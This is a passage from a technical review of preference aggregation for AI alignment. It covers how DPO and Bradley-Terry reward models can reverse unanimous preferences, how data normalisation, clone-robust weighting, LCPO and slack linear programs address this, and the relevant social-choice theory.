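This guarantee concerns how much each response's probability changes, so the response everyone prefers can still be the less likely one after training. Suppose everyone prefers a to b and the implied reward of a is 1.5 higher. With τ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a against b by e³, or about 20. If the starting model was 100 times as likely to produce b as a, the trained model is still about five times as likely to produce b.

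Real language models cannot assign probabilities to all responses independently. If a policy π(a) is proportional to π₀(a)e^(θ · x_a), with fixed features x_a, its implied reward is τθ · x_a plus a constant, so the DPO loss is exactly the loss of a linear reward model with weights τθ. The theorem of Ge and colleagues therefore applies, and in the four-response example DPO would raise the probability of c relative to c' although every voter prefers c'. Replacing θ · x_a with the output of a small ReLU network, divided by τ, also extends Theorem 3 to DPO. The question appears to be open for transformer policies.

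*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a different kind of reversal, in which all annotators have the same utilities. Three responses a₁, a₂ and a₃ have utilities 2, 3 and 1, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data. The starting policy is uniform, and a single parameter θ makes the new probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. If comparisons between a₁ and a₃ are far more common than the others, fitting them with DPO gives a positive θ. This makes a₁ more likely than a₂ and lowers the policy's average utility below its starting value.

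Every annotator prefers a₂ to a₁, but noise makes them choose a₁ 27% of the time, so the labels on that pair are not unanimous. The policy also cannot produce the shared ranking a₂, a₁, a₃. A positive θ ranks the responses a₁, a₃, a₂ and a negative θ reverses that order, so every choice of θ contradicts at least one shared preference. By contrast, the models in Ge and colleagues' theorem can satisfy every unanimous preference.

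Which preferences DPO contradicts in this example depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare all three pairs equally often, DPO ranks a₂ first. If they compare a₁ with a₂ as often as a₂ with a₃, but compare a₁ with a₃ more than about 3.65 times as often as either of those pairs, direct calculation shows that DPO ranks a₁ above a₂.

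## Changing which comparisons are collected and how they are weighted

In the DPO example above, the ranking depended on how often annotators compared each pair. Developers choose which comparisons to collect and can weight them afterwards, so they could try to prevent reversals this way while keeping the Bradley-Terry loss and the linear reward. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this works in an idealised case, where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and have equal lengths. Real data are much less even, and correcting only part of the imbalance can create new reversals.

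### How strongly one comparison affects the weights

Let z be the difference vector of a comparison, the preferred response's features minus the other's. The comparison contributes ln(1 + e^(−θ · z)) to the loss, and a step of gradient descent moves θ in proportion to

(1 − σ(θ · z)) × z.

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcome. The direction of z determines which way θ moves, and its length determines how far. Repeating a comparison multiplies its effect by the number of copies. When θ is zero, every comparison has an error of one half, so a comparison of length 10 moves θ as far as a thousand comparisons of length 0.01.

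The length of a divisive pair's difference vector also affects which weights θ minimise that pair's loss. For a 70:30 split, the loss is lowest when the gap is 0.85. A difference vector of length 1 produces that gap when the weight along its direction is 0.85, but one of length 10 requires a weight of only 0.085. Divisive pairs with long difference vectors therefore do the most to keep the weights small.

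### A guarantee for evenly spread comparisons

A linear voter's preference depends only on the direction of the difference vector, so Hollender and Kraiczy describe a data set by how often each direction occurs and how long its difference vectors are. In their idealised setting, every direction is equally common, every difference vector has length 1, and every voter judges every comparison. They prove (Theorem 4) that every loss-minimising θ then respects every unanimous direction, provided at least two voters' weight vectors point in different directions. Because the guarantee covers all directions, it also applies to responses outside the data.

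For the Bradley-Terry loss, there is a short way to see why. If s is the reward gap in favour of the response a voter prefers, the loss can be split into two parts:

ln(1 + e^(−s)) = ½[ln(1 + e^(−s)) + ln(1 + e^s)] − ½s.

The part in brackets is the same for s and −s, so it doesn't depend on which response the voter prefers. Its average over all directions depends only on the length of θ. By symmetry, the average of −½s is a negative constant times θ · uᵢ, where uᵢ is voter i's weight vector rescaled to length 1. Therefore, for any fixed length of θ, the total loss is lowest when θ points along u₁ + ... + uₙ. This sum is a non-negative combination of the voters' weight vectors, which is the condition for respecting every unanimous direction.

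Theorem 4 also covers other losses that are convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie. Its proof starts with one voter and compares weight vectors of the same length. Since the directions are evenly spread, these vectors all produce the same distribution of gap sizes and differ only in which gaps have the wrong sign. Turning the weight vector θ towards the voter's vector corrects some of those signs, so that voter's loss falls.

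Now suppose θ reverses a unanimous direction x of length 1, so that θ · x is negative. Hollender and Kraiczy turn θ towards x without changing its length. One way to do this is to reflect it:

θ′ = θ − 2(θ · x)x.

For every voter i, vᵢ · θ′ exceeds vᵢ · θ by −2(θ · x)(vᵢ · x), which is positive because θ · x is negative and vᵢ · x is positive. Therefore θ′ is closer in direction to every voter's vector and has a lower loss for every voter, so θ cannot be a minimiser. If θ · x is zero, a slightly different direction that all voters still favour has a negative product with θ, and the same argument applies.

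Requiring two voters to differ ensures that a minimum exists. If all voters had the same direction, lengthening θ in that direction would always reduce the Bradley-Terry loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy note that the lengths can vary within some bound if their distribution is the same for every direction and every voter. The assumption that directions are uniform is much stronger, and no finite data set satisfies it exactly. The theorem does not give a number of comparisons that would be enough, and the paper that proves it leaves such bounds to future work. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the guarantee also requires control over how developers sample the comparisons.

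### Why equal directions are not enough

Proposition 1 shows that uniform directions do not guarantee PO if lengths vary with direction. In its two-feature example, each difference vector runs from the centre of an ellipse to its edge. The ellipse is slightly taller than wide, so vertical vectors are longer than horizontal ones. Slightly more than half of the voters have the weight vector (1, 1), and the rest have one that points in almost the opposite direction.

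The longer vertical comparisons push the second weight up more strongly, but a smaller weight is enough to produce a given gap, and this second effect is larger. If the height exceeds the width by a small fraction η, the fitted weights are roughly proportional to (1 − η/3, 1 − 2η/3). This vector is outside the cone formed by the voters' weight vectors, so it reverses a preference that both groups share.

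When vertical comparisons are twice as long as horizontal ones and the groups are almost equal and opposite, the fit lies about 7 degrees outside the cone, by direct calculation. The groups agree on only a very narrow range of directions, so the proposition is no reason to expect frequent reversals. Hollender and Kraiczy say they used GPT-6 to complete the proof and verified it themselves.

Uneven lengths can also be harmless if the directions are uneven in a matching way. Suppose the difference vectors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with the second feature varying twice as much as the first. Halving the second feature makes their distribution the same in every direction. A linear reward can compensate by doubling the second weight, so the rescaling doesn't affect the fitted ranking. The argument for the Bradley-Terry loss then applies, and the fit to the original data respects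 every unanimous direction.

Normalising the lengths of these difference vectors can create a reversal. Suppose two thirds of voters have the weight vector (1, 1) and one third have (−1, −1.04). Both groups value a change of (1.02, −1) at 0.02, so both prefer it. The original fit gives the first feature a slightly larger weight than the second and orders the pair correctly. If developers rescale every difference vector to length 1, the fitted weights become about (0.57, 0.67), and the same change gets a reward of about −0.09. Rescaling makes the lengths equal but leaves the directions concentrated around the second feature's axis.

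### Majority preferences under even coverage

The ideal data do not guarantee PMC. Theorem 5 extends PMC to the whole feature space, so θ must agree with the majority on every direction if any weight vector can. Suppose a share p of voters have the weight vector (0, 1) and the rest have (1, 0). If p is just below one half, PMC requires θ to point exactly along (1, 0).

With evenly spread data, the Bradley-Terry fit instead points along (1 − p, p). At a 51:49 split, it is about 44 degrees from the majority's vector and reverses 24% of the directions that the majority prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PMC fails for every strictly convex loss that meets the conditions of Theorem 4. At an even split, symmetry makes the two weights equal. A slight change in the split moves the minimiser only slightly, so it cannot jump to (1, 0).

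They doubt that PMC is desirable here, because it would make the reward switch entirely from one group's vector to the other's as p crosses one half, and many applications may call for a compromise. In this example, each group influences the fit in proportion to its size, and the fit still matches every preference the groups share.

### The same effect in trained reward models

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied how representation distance affects the training of reward models built from language models. Representation distance is the length of the difference between the final-layer vectors of the two responses being compared. For the weights of a linear score head, the size of the gradient equals the prediction error times this distance. Under a smoothness assumption, they show that the size of the gradient for the rest of the model is at most a constant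 times the same product.

They grouped comparisons with nearly equal prediction errors and found that gradients still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known, pairs that test reasoning had the smallest average distances and gradients. In many of these pairs, the two responses differ by a single mistake. For example, in one pair of programs for finding a number's largest prime factor, the wrong program checks whether the original number is prime instead of checking the factor.

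Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's loss by the running average distance divided by that comparison's own distance, which gives close pairs more weight and distant pairs less. They tested it on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, training each on two data sets of 80,000 comparisons. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, before and after the correction.

| Base model | Training data | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
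|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4 → 80.7 | 72.3 → 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7 → 76.9 | 75.2 → 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5 → 80.7 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1 → 74.6 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

With five random seeds and 40,000 training comparisons, the average gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 percentage points on reasoning and 1.5 ± 0.6 overall. One trained pair of models also showed overall gains on three other benchmarks, from 57.9% to 59.0% on RM-Bench, 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2 and 50.8% to 51.3% on Preference Proxy Evaluations. Some categories got worse, including chat, where accuracy for Llama trained on Skywork fell from 86.0% to 83.8%.

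These experiments show that distance affects the training of real reward models and that correcting for it helps with fine distinctions. Xie and colleagues did not test PO. Their accuracy figures measure how often the model prefers the response known to be better, so they do not show how it treats pairs on which several voters agree.

NormBT also differs from the normalisation in Theorem 4. It divides the loss by the length of z, whereas Theorem 4 requires dividing z by its length before computing the loss. When θ is zero, the two changes give the same gradient up to a common factor. As θ grows, a comparison with a short z soon has a wide gap if z is rescaled, and its gradient becomes negligible. Under NormBT the gap remains small, so the gradient stays almost at full size.

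In the four-response example with opposed groups, the choice of correction has a large effect. As ε approaches zero, rescaling the difference vectors gives weights of about (−0.27, 1.93), while dividing the loss by their lengths gives about (−3.23, 6.78). Both corrections rank c' above c and respect every unanimous direction, but they also rank b above a, although two thirds of voters prefer a. The model's probability that a beats b is 43% with rescaling and only 4% with division by length.

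Xie and colleagues warn that NormBT could amplify noise from near-duplicates. They argue this is less of a concern in their data because most comparisons come from human annotators or careful curation, and pairs with identical ratings have been removed.

### Preventing near-copies from changing the result

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, reweight the loss for a different purpose: to keep the reward function nearly unchanged when developers add a response that is nearly identical to an existing one. The usual Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large scores lacks this property even when every response has its own score. The fit ranks responses by average win rate, so a copy of one rival makes that rival count twice.

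Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply each comparison's loss by the weights of both responses. In their example, the space is the unit square, and the data contain the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the new response gets 0.395. The two similar responses have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone, so the other two weights fall only slightly. They prove that a fit with these weights is robust to near-copies if annotators' rewards vary smoothly across the space and the data contain the true win rate for every pair.

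In a small test, they asked GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. They then trained neural networks on the simulated preferences. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the ordinary loss, but barely changed the rewards under the weighted loss. They present this as one case in which near-copies cause a problem and draw no conclusion about how common such cases are.

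Like the ordinary fit, the weighted fit respects unanimous preferences when every response has its own score and every voter compares every pair. It ranks responses by a win rate that counts each rival according to its weight, so the earlier argument about win totals still applies.

The result does not cover linear rewards, for which these weights can make a reversal larger. In the four-response example, suppose a and b each have one third of the weight, while c and c' share the remaining third. As ε approaches zero, the fitted reward weights approach (0.468, 0) instead of (0.355, 0.165). The reward of c' minus that of c is then −0.47ε instead of −0.19ε. Weighting against near-copies reduces the influence of comparisons between them, while normalising lengths increases it, so a developer who wants both properties would need to combine the two with care.

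### Checks for a real data set

If the encoder is frozen, developers can compute every difference vector before training and see whether a few long comparisons account for most of the total length. To examine the directions, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest rescaling the difference vectors to length 1 and applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Including both z and −z for each comparison avoids an arbitrary choice of sign. If the directions were uniform over d features, each component would account for 1/d of the variance.

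Unequal variance across the PCA components reveals an imbalance, but there can be an imbalance even when the variance is equal. Suppose all comparisons lie along the axes of two features, with equal numbers on each, so that PCA finds equal variance in both directions. If 60% of voters have the weight vector (1, −0.1) and 40% have (−1, 0.2), the fitted weights are about (0.41, −0.41). Both groups prefer a change of (0.15, 1), but the fitted weights give it a negative reward.

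The order of the corrections also matters. If the difference vectors have unequal variances, rescaling them to length 1 straight away can cause the reversal described earlier. Developers could first whiten them by transforming the features linearly so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the difference vectors are normally distributed, whitening makes their directions uniform, and rescaling them to length 1 is then safe. Whitening alone does not change the fitted ranking unless training penalises or limits the weights.

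If some directions remain rare, developers can give their comparisons more weight. For example, if a region of directions contains 10% of the comparisons but would contain 50% under uniform coverage, its comparisons should get a weight of 5 and the others a weight of about 0.56. Large weights make the fit depend on a few labels. Where a direction has no comparisons at all, weighting cannot help, and developers have to collect more data.

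| Step | What is proved | What is only suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise lengths | PO holds for linear voters if directions are also uniform; otherwise it can fail | Fewer reversals in ordinary data |
| Inspect directions with PCA | Unequal components mean that directions are not uniform | A threshold below which imbalance is harmless |
| Reweight directions | Exact uniformity restores the conditions of Theorem 4 | Approximate uniformity in a finite data set is enough |
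| Reduce the weight of near-copies | Free scores stay stable when copies are added | Any benefit for PO with linear rewards |

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether a feature space has a natural standard of evenness for rebalancing data. Stretching one feature changes which directions count as evenly spread without changing what any voter prefers. Developers might also want comparisons to reflect users' actual requests, which would leave some directions rare.

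These checks do not correct for asking different people about different pairs, because Theorem 4 assumes that every voter judges every comparison. They also apply most directly to a frozen encoder. If training updates the encoder, the difference vectors change, so Xie and colleagues recompute the distances during training. Without the running average that adjusts for changes in scale, the average RewardBench score of Gemma 2B trained on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% achieved with the uncorrected loss.

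## Rules that enforce unanimity, and violation rates on real rankings

Redesigning the data protects unanimous pairs only under demanding conditions. Developers can instead make unanimity a constraint on the reward. Ge and colleagues proposed a voting rule that does this. Nasipuri and colleagues proposed linear programs for the same purpose and measured how often the resulting rewards and a Bradley-Terry fit reverse unanimous pairs in real rankings.

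### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. The classical Copeland rule ranks responses by this score and satisfies PO, but often no linear reward can produce the resulting ranking. Ge and colleagues therefore propose leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO), which fills the ranking one place at a time, from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring remaining response that some weight vector can put there without reversing a unanimous pair.

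In the following example, three voters value five responses with three features.

| Response | Features | Voter 1, weights (10, −1, −2) | Voter 2, weights (−2, 10, −1) | Voter 3, weights (−1, −2, 10) | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | (1, 1, 1) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| X | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| P | (4, 0, 0) | 40 | −8 | −4 | 1 |
| Q | (0, 4, 0) | −4 | 40 | −8 | 1 |
| R | (0, 0, 4) | −8 | −4 | 40 | 1 |

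All three voters prefer M to X, and this is the only preference they all share. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks X above M. Its weights are about −0.067 on each feature, which gives X a reward of 0, M a reward of −0.20 and the other three options −0.27.

LCPO builds its ranking as follows.

1. M has the highest score, so the rule tests M for first place. M's features are the average of the other four responses' features, so its reward is always the average of their rewards and cannot exceed all of them. M fails.
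2. X is next. The weights (−1, −1, −1) would put X first, but any weights that do so also put X above M. X fails.
3. P, Q and R are tied. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, it tests P, which passes because voter 1's weights put P first and M above X.
4. With P in first place, M passes the test for second place, X for third and Q for fourth, which leaves R last.

The result is P, M, X, Q, R, which is voter 1's own ranking. A different tie-break would have put Q or R first.

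Each test is a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints and can be solved quickly with standard software. To test whether M can rank first, the program searches for weights that satisfy r(M) ≥ r(P) + 1 and the same inequality for Q, R and X. Requiring a gap of 1 excludes no ranking, because the weights can be scaled up. Adding the four inequalities gives 4r(M) ≥ r(P) + r(Q) + r(R) + r(X) + 4. But the other four rewards sum to 4r(M), so no weights can satisfy all four inequalities.

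### Guarantees, cost and assumptions

LCPO satisfies PO by construction. It also satisfies PMC, because an attainable ranking that agrees with every majority is the Copeland ranking, and each of its responses passes the test for its place. Ge and colleagues also prove that LCPO ranks a response first if more than half of the voters do, and that LCPO's top response stays first if a voter moves it higher in their own ranking. The theorem against rules that use only majority directions does not apply, since LCPO also uses which majorities are unanimous. However, LCPO can violate separability, which requires that if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, the combined group also produces it.

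LCPO needs at most m(m + 1)/2 tests for m responses, which is 15 for five responses and about two million for 2,000. Every test includes a constraint for each unanimous pair. LCPO also replaces loss minimisation. Hollender and Kraiczy focus on loss-based rules partly because such rules fit existing training pipelines.

The guarantees assume that each voter's ranking is linear, which ensures that at least one attainable ranking respects every unanimous pair. If all three voters had ranked M first, no weights would have respected every unanimous pair, and LCPO could not have filled even first place. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that developers cannot check this assumption without collecting complete rankings.

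LCPO needs only the majority directions and a list of unanimous pairs as input, not those complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these by sampling, or by fitting a weight vector to each voter's answers to infer that voter's full ranking. Errors in the list of unanimous pairs matter more than errors in an ordinary fit, because LCPO must follow every listed pair. If five voters agree on a pair but each records the wrong answer 5% of the time, the pair will look unanimous only 77% of the time. LCPO would also enforce any agreement that appears only by chance in a small sample.

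Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compared LCPO with a Bradley-Terry fit on the six responses from Ge and colleagues' theorem, with ε = 0.01 and 60% of voters in the majority. With δ set to 2, voters with weights (1, 1) still preferred c' to c, which avoids the error in the published proof. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, Bradley-Terry ranked c above c' in all 30 runs, while LCPO never did. Both methods ranked a first, so LCPO's top choice was no better for the smaller group.

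Rawat also added noise to the labels. If the noise scale multiplies the differences in value, as is usual, each voter would choose c' over c only about 62% of the time. The labels alone would then not show that the pair is unanimous, so LCPO's perfect record appears to depend on the unanimous pair being specified in advance.

LCPO enforces unanimity only among the responses on its list. In the five-response example, the weights (4, −1, −2) produce the ranking P, M, X, Q, R with gaps of at least 1, so the linear program could return these weights. But they give a new response at (1, 1, 2) a reward of −1, below X's reward of 0, although the three voters value the new response at 5, 6 and 17. LCPO also leaves the sizes of the gaps largely undetermined, and the optimal policy in RLHF depends on those sizes as well as on the order.

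### Adding a correction to each response

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that voters are linear. They add a separate correction s_a, called slack, to the reward of each response:

reward of a = θ · x_a + s_a.

With enough slack, the reward can produce any ranking, so they use as little as possible. Their slack program is a linear program that minimises the total size of the corrections, |s_a| summed over all responses, subject to

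θ · (x_a − x_b) + s_a − s_b ≥ η

whenever a must rank above b. The margin η is a small positive number. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1. Otherwise, the program could meet the margins by scaling up the weights, and the total slack would no longer measure how far the reward is from linear.

The required pairs include all the unanimous pairs and as many majority pairs as the program can keep without a cycle. To break cycles, the program orders the responses by how many rivals beat them, starting with the fewest, and drops any majority pair that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous pair, because if everyone prefers a to b, fewer rivals beat a than beat b. In the five-response example, P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, so the program drops one of these three pairs.

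With the slack included, the reward satisfies PO and PMC for any voters and any features. If one response beats every other by majority, the reward also ranks it first. The program has d + 2m variables for d features and m responses, and developers solve it once.

### A four-response example

The slack exists only for responses in the data. For a new response, the model has only the linear part θ · x, and minimising the slack may not produce a good one. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate this with one feature, one voter and a margin of 1. The table lists the responses in the voter's order and compares two possible weights.

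| Response | Feature | Linear reward, θ = −1/62 | With slack | Linear reward, θ = 1/63 | With slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1 | 0.02 | 1.03 | −0.02 | 2.95 |
| B | −2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 1.95 |
| D | 60 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A | −3 | 0.05 | −1.97 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With slack, both rewards reproduce the voter's ranking. The slack program's solution is θ = −1/62, because its total slack is 3.032, compared with 4.95 for θ = 1/63. But the linear part with θ = −1/62 ranks the responses A, B, C, D and gets four of the six pairs wrong. With θ = 1/63, it ranks them D, C, B, A and gets two wrong.

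Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for errors of the linear part, equal to λ times the total shortfall. The shortfall on a pair is the amount by which θ · (x_a − x_b) falls below η, or zero if it doesn't. Ideally, the program would instead count the required pairs on which the linear part misses the margin, but large problems of that kind are too hard to solve. They report that setting λ to 30 in this example gives θ = 0.0158, a slack of 4.95 and two inverted pairs.

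Direct calculation reproduces this result only if the penalty covers just the three pairs that are adjacent in the voter's ranking, in which case the two solutions tie at λ = 30. The program as defined penalises all six pairs, and the total shortfall is 5.10 at θ = −1/62 and 6.89 at θ = 1/63. The weight θ = −1/62 has both less slack and a smaller penalty, so it remains the solution whatever the value of λ, even though it inverts four pairs.

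The penalty fails here because it depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. The linear rewards of A, B and C differ by at most 0.04, so with a margin of 1 the shortfall on each pair is close to 1 whether its order is right or wrong. The penalty is in effect a hinge loss on the required pairs, and it has the same weakness as other losses that depend on gap size.

The linear part is also not guaranteed to satisfy PO in general. Both programs treat a unanimous pair the same way as any other majority pair. If they break cycles by counting majority defeats, the weights depend only on majority directions, so the theorem on such rules applies.

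### How much slack the constraints can require

If θ is zero, spacing the corrections η apart around zero satisfies every constraint. With four responses and a margin of 1, the corrections are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and their absolute values total 4. For m responses, the total is η⌊m²/4⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so the slack program never needs more than this. Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half this total by placing all the responses so close together that the linear part can barely separate them.

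The penalised program can use more slack as λ grows, but never more than (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of a required pair. This bound can be loose. In the four-response example it is 256, but the better ranking needs a slack of only 4.95.

The total slack can be positive even when some linear reward orders every required pair correctly, because the margin may be larger than any that weights between −1 and 1 can achieve. To prove that no linear reward orders every pair correctly, one must find non-negative multipliers for the required pairs, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of their difference vectors zero. In the LCPO example, the failed test for M gave such a sum, with a multiplier of 1 on each of the four pairs.

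### Rates on the Habermas Machine rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on rankings from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups of people deliberating about a question. The data contain 2,710 groups, each with five people who ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 groups at a time and represented each question and statement by a 768-dimensional vector from a pretrained text encoder. They scored each sample's 2,000 statements with the linear part of each reward, without the slack. The table gives the mean percentage of pairs reversed and its reported spread.

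| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All required pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24 ± 0.53 | 22.71 ± 0.62 | 17.51 ± 0.56 |
| Slack program | 0.65 ± 0.63 | 1.91 ± 1.37 | 1.59 ± 1.16 |
| Penalised program | 0.44 ± 0.35 | 1.72 ± 1.21 | 1.39 ± 0.98 |

These percentages imply that about a quarter of the required pairs were unanimous, or roughly 760 pairs per sample of 500 questions. Bradley-Terry therefore reversed about 17 of them, the slack program five and the penalised program three.

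All of these rates come from the rankings used for fitting, and the paper describes no held-out questions. PO is a condition on the preferences in the data, so it is reasonable to check for violations on the same data. But the rates do not show which method would rank new statements better. The comparison also favours the two programs because they directly optimise the order of the pairs used to score them, while Bradley-Terry fits all five votes on each pair, including the minority's.

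The number of features also makes a close fit easy. Each question has four statements, which give three independent gaps in reward. With 768 weights, a linear reward can in general reproduce any rankings on 256 questions, even random ones. Low violation rates on 500 questions may therefore partly reflect fitting noise.

The same reasoning suggests that the reversals were avoidable. There were slightly fewer unanimous pairs than weights, so unless the embeddings have an unusual structure, some weight vector orders every unanimous pair correctly. A program that required only the unanimous pairs to be ordered correctly would probably have reversed none. The two programs reversed a few because they were also fitted to about three times as many other majority pairs.

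Nasipuri and colleagues restricted the Bradley-Terry model's weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 iterations. Limits on the weights can themselves cause reversals, and an optimiser that stops early may not reach the minimiser. The 2.24% rate therefore applies only to this fit, and an unrestricted one might do better or worse.

### Fewer features change the comparison

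In an appendix, Nasipuri and colleagues used PCA to reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions. The table shows the percentage of unanimous pairs reversed in some of these runs, and the last row shows the percentage for the full embeddings.

| Questions | Features | Linear Bradley-Terry | Slack program | Penalised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 14.93 | 15.60 | 13.69 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.70 | 7.58 | 5.91 |
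| 500 | 150 | 8.34 | 10.90 | 9.26 |
| 500 | 250 | 6.29 | 9.51 | 8.04 |
| 500 | 500 | 3.34 | 6.74 | 5.07 |
| 500 | 768 | 2.24 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

In all eight runs with reduced features, Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the slack program, and in five of them it also reversed fewer than the penalised program. But it reversed more pairs overall. With 500 features, for example, it got 26.35% of the other majority pairs wrong, compared with 16.12% for the penalised program.

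A likely reason is that the programs weight a 5 to 0 preference the same as a 3 to 2 preference. When all rewards are equal and the two pairs have the same difference vector, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is five times as large for the unanimous pair as for the 3 to 2 pair. With 768 features, the programs can satisfy almost every required pair, so conflicts between pairs are rare. With fewer features, they violate some unanimous preferences to satisfy narrow majorities.

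The appendix therefore weakens the claim that the programs protect unanimity better than the usual loss. They do with the full embeddings, but the advantage mostly disappears when the linear reward has too few features to fit the data closely. Real reward models are trained on far more than 2,000 responses, so results with many responses per feature may be more relevant to them.

Nasipuri and colleagues also ran simulations in which voters' rankings varied randomly around a shared linear ranking. With 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, the penalised program had the fewest violations. Bradley-Terry had substantially more, and the gap widened as the voters' rankings diverged. With six responses and five features, a linear reward can generally produce any ranking, and neither program had any violations. These rates were also measured on the pairs used for fitting.

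### Large reward models

The Habermas Machine results concern a linear reward on a frozen encoder. Measuring the same rates for a large reward model requires several labels on each pair and a record of each annotator's choice. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference data sets keep such records. MultiPref does, and it has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. On 2,885 of these (27.6%), the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. All four agreed on at most that share, and on less if the two groups sometimes favoured different responses.

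In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to the required measurement. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They separated pairs on which annotators disagreed from high-agreement pairs, on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice.

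On high-agreement pairs, the models trained on majority labels gave the response they scored higher an average win probability of 79% on MultiPref and 75% on HelpSteer2. The averages were about the same on pairs that divided the annotators. Because the higher-scored response may not be the one the annotators preferred, these figures do not show how often the models reversed an agreed preference.

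Zhang and colleagues also report that these models matched 66.3% of individual annotators' labels on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2. These figures combine unanimous pairs with divisive ones, on which some errors were unavoidable, so they do not show how many errors occurred on unanimous pairs.

The size of the reward gap cannot replace the missing rates. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identify divisive pairs, using a score on which random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect identification gets 1. The same two models scored 0.458 and 0.482. A Bradley-Terry fit with separate scores would usually give divisive pairs smaller gaps if it used every vote, but these models were trained on majority labels and had to predict preferences on new prompts. Training on all the individual labels did not help much, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489.

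*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses both of these data sets and two others, but measures how closely groups of reward models match the share of votes for each response. It does not report accuracy on unanimous pairs either. How often large reward models reverse unanimous preferences therefore appears to be unknown.

MultiPref probably has enough data for an initial estimate. Researchers could train a reward model on the individual labels and report how often it reverses unanimous preferences, separately for training and held-out prompts. Reversals on training prompts would show whether fitting the labels overrides unanimous preferences, while reversals on held-out prompts would also include ordinary prediction errors. Comparing this model with one trained only on the unanimous pairs would help separate the two causes, since the second model would make prediction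 errors without having to fit any disagreement.

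## Defect or acceptable trade-off: the arguments

Without violation rates for large reward models, the arguments for and against tolerating reversals of unanimous preferences rest mainly on principle. Critics regard Pareto optimality (PO) as a minimum requirement for any method of combining preferences. Defenders can reply that unanimous labels are weaker evidence than they appear, and that a model with few parameters cannot fit every preference.

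### PO among the requirements of voting theory

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, that a method that violates PO ignores "the strongest possible consensus signal", though they do not claim that perfect unanimity is common. They also argue that such a method falls below a baseline that every standard voting rule meets. PMC is not such a baseline, because some respected rules, including the Borda count, fail it.

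Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 also bears on how much weight PO deserves. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that such a rule can satisfy both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it always follows one particular voter. Independence means that the group's order of a and b depends only on how the voters order those two. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the usual lesson is to weaken independence.

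A Bradley-Terry fit with free scores violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it ranks responses by Borda count, which depends on each response's record against every other response. With a linear reward, the fit also no longer guarantees that unanimous preferences are respected. Arrow's theorem does not make this further loss unavoidable, since leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO) respects unanimous preferences without always following the same voter.

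One well-known principle in voting theory conflicts with unanimity, namely that people should decide their own private matters. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Amartya Sen's theorem about this conflict to RLHF. The theorem states that no rule can accept every set of preferences, satisfy PO and also give at least two people the final say over some private matter. In Sen's example, at most one of two men may read a certain book. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, and lastly for the other man to read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, then to read it himself, and lastly for nobody to read it.

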